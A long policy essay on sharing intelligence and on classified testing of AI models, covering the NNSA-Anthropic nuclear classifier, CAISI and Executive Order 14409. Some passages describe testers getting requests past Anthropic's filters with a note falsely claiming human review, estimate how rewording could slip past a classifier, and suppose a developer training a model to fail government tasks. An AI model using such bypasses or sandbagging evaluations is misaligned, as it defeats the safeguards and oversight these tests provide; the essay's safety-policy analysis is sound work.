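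The separation of the two roles is worth copying, because an officer who wants to protect a source might otherwise dismiss the threat as too vague. But the exception for sources and operations is broad, and outsiders can rarely check how agencies use it. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, press-freedom groups sued to find out whether US agencies had known of a threat to him. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the agencies refuse to confirm or deny having any records. Congress has since required agencies to tell the FBI Director immediately when they warn a US person inside the country of an imminent threat, and the FBI must keep a record, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*.

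The recipient of a warning also has to believe it. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack large gatherings in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

In June 2001, an FBI analyst met New York agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, and showed them surveillance photographs from a meeting in Malaysia. She had found NSA reports linking one of the men there, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognized. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so she kept the information to herself. A CIA analyst who also met the agents knew that Mihdhar had a US visa,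 but nobody asked him what he knew and he did not volunteer it. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

In late August the FBI began to look for Mihdhar. An agent on the Cole case wanted to join the search, but the same analyst thought the rules barred him from it and required him to destroy his copy of the request. The 9/11 Commission found that the NSA had already approved passing its information to the agent. The FBI gave the search to another agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, with 30 days to respond. On September 11, Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon.

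The Commission thought investigators might have found Mihdhar with more resources and a different approach, but that they would have needed luck as well as skill. The case is therefore weak evidence that better sharing would have prevented the attacks, but much stronger evidence that people obey restrictions they misunderstand. Everyone involved was confused about the rules. The analyst could see the prohibition on the reports but apparently did not know about the permission. The current ORCON guidance addresses this by requiring any advance approval to appear in the distribution list or at the start of the information, and to state clearly whom it covers.

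More broadly, the Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that someone can predict who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials risked punishment for sharing information but not for failing to share it. Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004, and the Federation of American Scientists (2012) linked the later directive on tear lines to that law.

ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community* (2009) gave agencies a "responsibility to provide". Cleared staff with a relevant task should normally be able to discover that a report exists, even if they cannot yet read it, and then request it. The official in charge of the report presumes that the requester needs to know. To refuse on grounds of risk, the official must cite specific facts showing that the danger of sharing significantly outweighs the need.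 When weighing a request, the official must also consider the harm that refusing could do. A regulator or an AI company could adopt the same procedure for safety findings, starting with a searchable list of titles.

### The leaks that followed wider access

After 2001 the State Department made many of its cables available on a military network for Secret information so that more officials could use them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of these cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department responded by cutting the network's access to its cables. The Pentagon disabled copying to discs and portable drives on most of the network's computers, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programs against insider threats.

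These controls did not stop Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, from posting classified documents on the chat service Discord until his arrest in April 2023. He worked in information technology and had a Top Secret clearance, which let him reach information he did not need for his job, Good Morning America reported. Lawfare's *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* reports that investigators blamed unsupervised night shifts and confusion between access to a classified system and need-to-know, among other factors.

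Jack Teixeira's colleagues had noticed that something was wrong, but his unit failed to act properly after at least four security incidents. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News. Someone once told him to shred a note, but nobody checked what it contained or whether he had destroyed it. The Air Force then promised to enforce need-to-know better, clarify duties to report worrying behavior and improve training, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*.

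Manning and Teixeira could both read large numbers of complete classified documents, many of them irrelevant to their work. The 2009 directive requires both a relevant task and a clearance for access, and the 9/11 Commission had asked for records of who opened what. The leaks are good evidence against giving everyone with a clearance the full text of everything on a network, but little evidence against using tear lines to send short, stripped-down warnings to people who need them.

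### Two standing bargains

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence under arrangements known as the Five Eyes, which grew out of wartime codebreaking. In 1946 Britain and the US agreed to exchange signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications) by default and to negotiate exceptions. They also agreed that neither would deal with a third country on signals intelligence without the other's agreement. The other three countries joined over the next decade.

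The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement covers nuclear weapons, including design information that US law treats as Restricted Data. The US had stopped sharing such information with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain then developed its own weapons and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The next year, Congress allowed the government to share design information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. Weapons scientists from both countries still meet in joint working groups. Part of the agreement had to be renewed periodically until a 2024 amendment removed the expiry date.

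Both bargains have probably lasted because each side has something the other wants now and expects to want more of later. Britain brought listening posts around the world to one and its own weapons research to the other. Routine also matters, because officials don't have to justify sharing each report when exchange is the default, and technical staff who work together for years learn whom they can trust. After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the 1980s, the US cut back military intelligence sharing, but cooperation on signals intelligence survived.

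The third-party rule is the other likely reason. Michael Clarke, a British defense analyst, wrote in *Judgment undermines intelligence co-operation* that countries share little of real value without tight control over its use. He was responding to a 2010 decision in which a British court ordered the publication of a summary of US intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British government had warned that publication would seriously harm intelligence sharing. The two countries kept sharing intelligence, and in 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. The episode suggests that a mature partnership can survive a breach of the rule, though it also shows how the rule can keep evidence of official wrongdoing from the public.

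### How far the precedent fits AI

Tear lines fit threat intelligence about AI well. A warning that a group plans to steal model weights has the same structure as a warning about a bomb, and the list of warning signs that NNSA wrote for Anthropic served much the same purpose as a tear line. Advance approvals, reply deadlines and reasons for refusal would also suit evidence shared between companies and governments.

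The duty to warn fits less well. It would not cover a plot to steal model weights, because that does not involve killing, serious injury or kidnapping. It also would not normally cover a finding that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons, because there is no specific plot or particular victim.

Ownership is a larger difference. The Director of National Intelligence can settle a dispute between the CIA and the NSA, but has no such power over an AI company that refuses to share a test result. In a June 2026 order, the White House asked developers to voluntarily give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners receive them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). If a company shares evidence under a contract that works like ORCON, it can stop the government from warning a competitor with the same flaw. The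 company and the government should therefore agree before testing starts on what the government may pass on in an emergency, and to whom.

Nationality is another obstacle. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and the US normally grants clearances only to citizens. The 2009 rules on discovering reports cover only "U.S. persons", which include permanent residents but not researchers on temporary visas. The person best able to repair a model may therefore be unable to read the finding or even learn that it exists. An unclassified tear line avoids this problem if it contains enough detail for the repair.

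Evidence about AI safety sometimes can't be separated from the way it was obtained. In the invented report, a writer can remove the source and keep the fact, because the plan to bribe a contractor exists whether the agencies learned of it from an informant or an intercept. The results of a model test may be harder to separate. Suppose government testers find that a model correctly answers 14 of 20 questions drawn from classified weapons research. If they remove the questions and answers, the company learns that it has a problem but not what to fix. If they name the topics, they may reveal which steps in building a weapon are hard. A jailbreak is even harder to separate, because the prompt that gets past the safeguards is both the finding and the method.

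An agency may need to protect an informant for decades, but a company can often publish the details of a jailbreak once it has repaired every model on which the jailbreak works, because the jailbreak has then lost most of its usefulness to attackers. This does not apply to a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can make every user install a repaired copy.

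## Testing company models against classified knowledge

An AI company can test its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons only against public information. In its safety report on o1, a 2024 model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It believed that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. Governments can fill this gap with cleared evaluators, who have security clearances and can compare a model's answers with classified information.

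### The procedure

A classified test has five steps:

1. The company and the agency agree on terms. These cover which models the agency receives, how long before release, who may see the results and what happens to the agency's copy afterwards. The two sides should also list the kinds of results that the agency expects to classify. Otherwise the company may hand over a model and only then discover that its engineers cannot read the findings.
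2. They bring the model and the secrets together. Testers cannot type a classified question into a company's ordinary servers, so the company installs the model in a classified computing environment. Alternatively, cleared staff visit the company and ask only unclassified questions. This is quicker, and their knowledge still helps them recognize a dangerous answer, but they can't test the most sensitive steps, and company staff can see which answers interest them.
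3. They choose the versions. If a model refuses to answer, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards worked. A version with reduced safeguards shows what the model can do, and the release version shows what an ordinary user would get. Testers need both, because someone may later find a way past the safeguards.
4. The cleared evaluators test the model. They ask questions drawn from classified material, press for detail, and judge how much further the answers would take someone who already has a library and a search engine.
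5. The agency returns something that the company's uncleared engineers can use, such as a score for each broad topic, a list of warning signs or a verdict on a proposed repair. Ideally it then tests the repaired model.

The second step is much easier if the computers already exist. US intelligence agencies formed a partnership with Amazon in 2013 that let them handle classified material in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon later invested billions in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly credits that partnership for Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* notes that the Department of Energy also had Top Secret servers from Amazon before it tested Claude. OpenAI instead worked with Microsoft to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research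 and nuclear weapon safety*. The model was meant to help scientists at the nuclear laboratories with their research, but cleared testers could use it too.

In either arrangement, the company must trust the government with its weights, unless it uses something like a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read. A company without a cloud partner that already serves the intelligence agencies would probably wait much longer for a classified test.

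### The nuclear filter

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June. Axios reported that the pilot would run until February 2025 and that Anthropic would not disclose the findings because they were sensitive. In October 2024, about six months after NNSA started testing, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

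In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced that they had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA drew on what its staff had learned from attacking Claude to write a list of warning signs, which it called risk indicators. Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier.

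To test the classifier without using real users' conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

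NNSA could label questions without breaking the rule against confirming suspected Restricted Data, probably because agreeing that a request for help with a bomb is worrying does not confirm any fact about bombs. Hundreds of labels could still reveal roughly what the agency worries about, so it has to consider what they reveal together, as with any other compilation.

The classifier reads conversations and doesn't change the model, so Anthropic can also keep using it after replacing the model. This matters because 16 months passed between the first test and the finished tool. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the method too, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

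Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, dismissed Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the classifier stops the public from building a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum judged that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less.

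Combining scattered public facts can be dangerous. That danger was central to the *Progressive* case, and a capable model can search and combine far more material than one journalist could. NNSA is one of the few organizations that could test whether Claude's answers go beyond what a competent physicist could find in the open literature, but its findings are secret.

### What a few hundred prompts can show

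News reports generally gave the classifier's accuracy as 96%. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. This overall accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of prompts, which was therefore about 73%. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same classifier would have been 97.4% accurate.

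With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. With a sample that size, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. A user who rewords a request 20 times has a good chance of getting at least one version past a classifier that misses 5%, though the blocked attempts would probably draw attention to the account.

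The absence of false alarms in a test only limits how high the false-alarm rate is likely to be. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent test prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is 3.75% for 80 benign prompts and would still be 1% for 300.

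Those rates matter because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million are attempts to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier catches 95 of them.

| Highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test | Benign prompts tested without a false alarm | False alarms in a million conversations | Share of flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
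| 3.75% | 80 | 37,500 | about 1 in 400 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations and that nobody tuned the classifier on them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the same prompts served both purposes, the published rates probably make the classifier look better than it is.

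Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. That conclusion was too strong for a test of about 80 clear-cut examples. The same account reports that in real use, when nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, recognized them as harmless.

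If the software doing this second check can discard most false alarms, a 1% false-alarm rate may be tolerable in a tool that monitors traffic, though it would be a serious nuisance in one that blocked every flagged conversation. Anthropic was applying the classifier experimentally to only a percentage of Claude's traffic. It could learn much more by having a person check a large random sample of those conversations, both flagged and unflagged. Even then, the miss rate would be hard to measure because real attempts are so rare.

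### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS group

NNSA covers nuclear weapons, but companies also need to know about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where expertise is spread across many agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was meant to give companies a single point of contact. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

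In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were ongoing (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By late October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

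NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, but NIST did not report how many evaluations used classified knowledge, so the total is stronger evidence of company cooperation than of testing by cleared experts.

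CAISI's current mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For classified knowledge, it relies on other parts of the government, which it brings together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense (with the NSA), Energy (with ten national laboratories) and Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency).

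By May 2026 the group had participants from more than 10 agencies. They develop tests together, attack models in joint exercises and assess risks. Experts from these agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

Working through CAISI is a sensible way to divide the work. A company negotiates once with CAISI instead of explaining its model separately to each agency, and an agency can lend an expert for a few weeks without building its own AI testing team. But the arrangement also adds a step between the expert who finds a problem and the engineer who must fix it. If a biologist's finding is classified, CAISI can't give the engineer a readable version until the biologist's agency, as the originator, approves the wording.

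### Who should do the testing

Governments can use their own cleared staff, clear some of the company's employees, or hire cleared outside contractors. Each choice has a different weakness.

| | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Ability to explain results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Quick to start, since they already have clearances and secure rooms, but few people have the right knowledge | Best on weapons and real threats, usually weaker on getting the most out of a model | Independent of the company, but exposed to political pressure | Can brief officials fully, but need an approved unclassified version for the company |
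| Company staff | Slow to clear, then fast at designing repairs | Best on the model, with only as much weapons knowledge as need-to-know allows | Weakest, because they judge their employer's product | Understand what engineers need, but cannot tell uncleared colleagues why |
| Outside contractors | Quick if they already have clearances and secure rooms, otherwise slow | Can combine both kinds, depending on whom they hire | Depends on who pays them and who else they work for | Can publish unclassified work, but face the same limits on secrets |

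Speed matters more under the White House's June 2026 order, because the government's early-access window lasts at most 30 days and a Top Secret clearance commonly takes months. An agency that starts vetting a chemist when the model arrives will miss the whole window. If a company waits for a classified finding before it starts vetting an engineer, it will have released the model by the time the engineer can read the finding. Both need to clear a small group of people in advance, including some who will have no classified work for long periods.

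Under the same order, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for advanced cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside this process has the expertise and access to catch an error. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

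Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already exist. That seems right, but a center that gets most of its income from the Defense Department would find it much harder to contradict the department than to contradict a developer. It would probably catch technical mistakes in the NSA's judgment, but it is a weaker safeguard when the department wants a particular result.

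The data company Scale AI signed a research agreement with CAISI's predecessor in February 2025 and published the first resulting test, DualChem, in October 2026. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and experts assembled the questions (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

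On DualChem, roughly 30 frontier models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. An engineer without a clearance can read that finding and start work on it the same day. DualChem is evidence that part of the problem can be addressed without secrets, but it cannot show whether a model knows the steps that the government keeps classified. Scale also sells testing to private companies, so it is less independent of the industry than the research centers Liu recommends.

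For the most sensitive subjects, it is probably best to divide the work. Government experts would write the questions and judge the answers, a research center would repeat a sample of the tests, and one or two company engineers with security clearances would help fix any problems found.

### Repairs without seeing the fault

Government testers can share some findings with a company in full. When testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked Anthropic's safeguards, they found that a note falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get a request past the filters. The attack relied on a software weakness that the testers could describe without classified knowledge, so Anthropic's engineers could read exactly what the testers had done, and they fixed the weakness.

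Suppose testers checking a model for weapons knowledge report only that it gives too much help with "the later stages of building a device". If an uncleared engineer makes the model refuse everything near that subject, it will also refuse questions from students and reactor engineers. A narrower fix may leave the dangerous answer in place. The engineer can't tell which mistake they have made, because the examples that would show it are classified.

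A colleague with a security clearance can help write rules for the filter, but a precise rule would reveal to every engineer who maintains the filter which technical step matters. The colleague must therefore either make the rule broader than necessary or keep it in a classified system, where it cannot protect the public product.

NNSA's method with Anthropic avoids much of this. Uncleared engineers propose a repair, cleared experts grade it, and the engineers try again without ever having to see the original fault. The agency should limit the number of rounds or the detail in each grade, because an engineer who could submit thousands of slightly different prompts could work out where the sensitive boundary lies. It should also base its final grade on prompts the engineers have never seen, which would remove one doubt about the 96% figure.

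Nationality restrictions can bar engineers from their own company's model. In 2026 an emergency US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic shut both models down for every user to ensure compliance, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and later restored them. If a classified test had found a flaw during that period, some of the people best able to fix it could not have accessed the model, even if they had received an unclassified description of the flaw.

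### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All these arrangements are voluntary, so they last only as long as the company and the government both want them. In late 2024, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive the change of president. They did, but CAISI's leadership has been less stable. In 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director after four days.

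In February 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages the department and its contractors from using a company's products. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract instead. In the same few days, OpenAI agreed to deploy models in the Pentagon's classified environments and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies (OpenAI, 2026).

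The courts have since reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

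Administration officials disagreed about Anthropic. In early September Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said "We trust Anthropic". The next day the Pentagon official Emil Michael said the company was still a designated risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

The dispute does not seem to have ended safety testing. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic was still in force in May, months after the dispute began, probably because CAISI belongs to a different department. It is less clear whether the nuclear work continues. Anthropic has described its collaboration with NNSA in the past tense, which may mean only that the project was finished. Anthropic also takes part in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a scientific program.

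Cyber testing is more exposed to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, because the NSA, which decides whether Anthropic's models cross the classified threshold, is part of that department. The department has labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label mainly concerns what the military buys and need not stop the NSA from testing a model. But Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give the department a version with its safeguards removed, since the department could use a bad result against it later in the dispute. Other companies could become hesitant for the same reason.

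According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the ruling, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But a company needs that same ability to repair a model after cleared testers find a problem. If the military insists on models that their developer cannot change, it will need its own engineers to make the repairs, or a procedure for inspecting and installing each new version.

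Companies and agencies could rely less on goodwill if their agreements barred using test results in contract disputes and if the testers worked in a different department from the buyers. Congress could make either rule binding. Without a law, a future secretary can renegotiate the agreements, as Lutnick's department already has, and a company can decline to sign the next one.

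## Releasing results from classified testing

Once cleared evaluators have a result, someone must decide who else may learn it. The developer needs enough detail to repair the model. Other agencies may have to warn hospitals or power companies, legislators want to know whether the testing works, and researchers want to check how the testers reached their conclusions. Anything made public will also be available to attackers. The main US rules for this decision are in an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, but they don't settle most of it.

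### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. As the order is worded, a model would not qualify if its only danger came from the information it could provide about pathogens.

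The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which receive it early, and can help choose those partners. In return, the government must accept appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, malicious insiders, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The order does not allow any of this to be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

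Only one clause of the order deals with releasing results. Under it, the agencies share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate", set a deadline or clearly name the official who decides. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, read the order as giving the NSA's director that power, but the text gives the director only the decision about coverage. "Assessments" most naturally means results, though it could include the method. The clause does not mention Congress, other agencies or the public.

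A developer waiting for its own test result has no deadline to cite, unlike an official who has requested a tear line. It also can't sue under the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

### What the government withheld

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The directive came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Because CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, the pause probably stopped some reports that contained no classified information.

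Budd objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that officials let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His best example was CAISI's finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had significant security vulnerabilities. A business choosing a model can act on that finding. Keeping it secret would have protected little, because DeepSeek had already published the models' weights and anyone could test them.

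The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, but the White House did not publish it. On August 3 an official said that if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it.

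Axios' *Scoop* describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

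Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It also sought the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the program. It asked for what its *Complaint* (2026) calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

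The White House science office soon produced 132 pages with nearly everything redacted, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the government's index:

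| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged deliberations and advice |
| A May draft of an executive order, which the government offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberations and advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the same law; confidential commercial information |

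The case for withholding the messages is fairly strong. The government drew the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists, and a firm with early access to a model that is good at hacking would be an attractive target for thieves.

The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it since, as the rules allow, or it may repeat classified information, such as the threshold. But the government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the seven pages, even though it had discussed the text with a group of companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by November 6.

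CAISI, now called CAISSI, has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worry that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more prominence and money.

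The story does not report that anyone has changed a finding. But the center had stopped publishing its research, so an outsider would have had little chance of noticing a change. Partners still publish some findings, as Scale AI did with the DualChem results in October.

### The case for secrecy

A realistic cyber test contains software with real flaws that a model must find and exploit. The NSA may know of flaws that no manufacturer has repaired. If it uses them in a test, publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. Even a list of the subjects tested could help an adversary work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this risk in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, though she opposes the order's secrecy.

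Publishing a test's tasks also spoils the test, because the tasks can end up in a model's training data by accident, and the model may then pass by remembering the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid government attention could instead train its model to fail those tasks. Either way, experts would have to write new tasks, and the government could no longer compare new models with old ones.

Results can guide attackers too. If a report identifies the best model for breaking into power grids, thieves learn which weights to steal and jailbreakers which model to target. Readers can also combine a series of detailed results to work out what the secret test covers, the same aggregation risk that worries intelligence officers.

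Developers may cooperate less if they expect publicity. Their agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a company that feared an embarrassing headline could stop supplying model versions that lack safeguards. Finally, publication is irreversible, whereas officials can still release a report they have withheld.

Delay also does irreversible damage, which weakens that last argument. A hospital can't undo an attack by installing a defense afterward. Protect Democracy points out that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so information about how the government reviews them can be out of date within weeks.

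### The case against secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a secret testing method. The NSA has great expertise in hacking, but its testers can make ordinary mistakes, such as giving up too early or writing a task that no model could complete. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 30. A model that can do 64% of such tasks should complete about 32 and be covered. If five of the tasks are broken, it will complete only about 29 (64% of 45) and not be covered. A reviewer who ran the tasks would probably find the fault, but someone who heard only that the model was "not covered" would have no reason to look for it.

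Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Small companies, academics and journalists cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. She adds that developers' staff may not know either if they lack clearances, and that many of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not know.

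Developers also cannot easily tell whether the rules apply to them. A company can ask the government about a model it is already building, but it would like to know before spending heavily on training. Companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favors the large companies, which have read the text.

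The uncertainty matters more because the government has already acted suddenly. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps have made the framework voluntary in name only. It gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the White House secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee.

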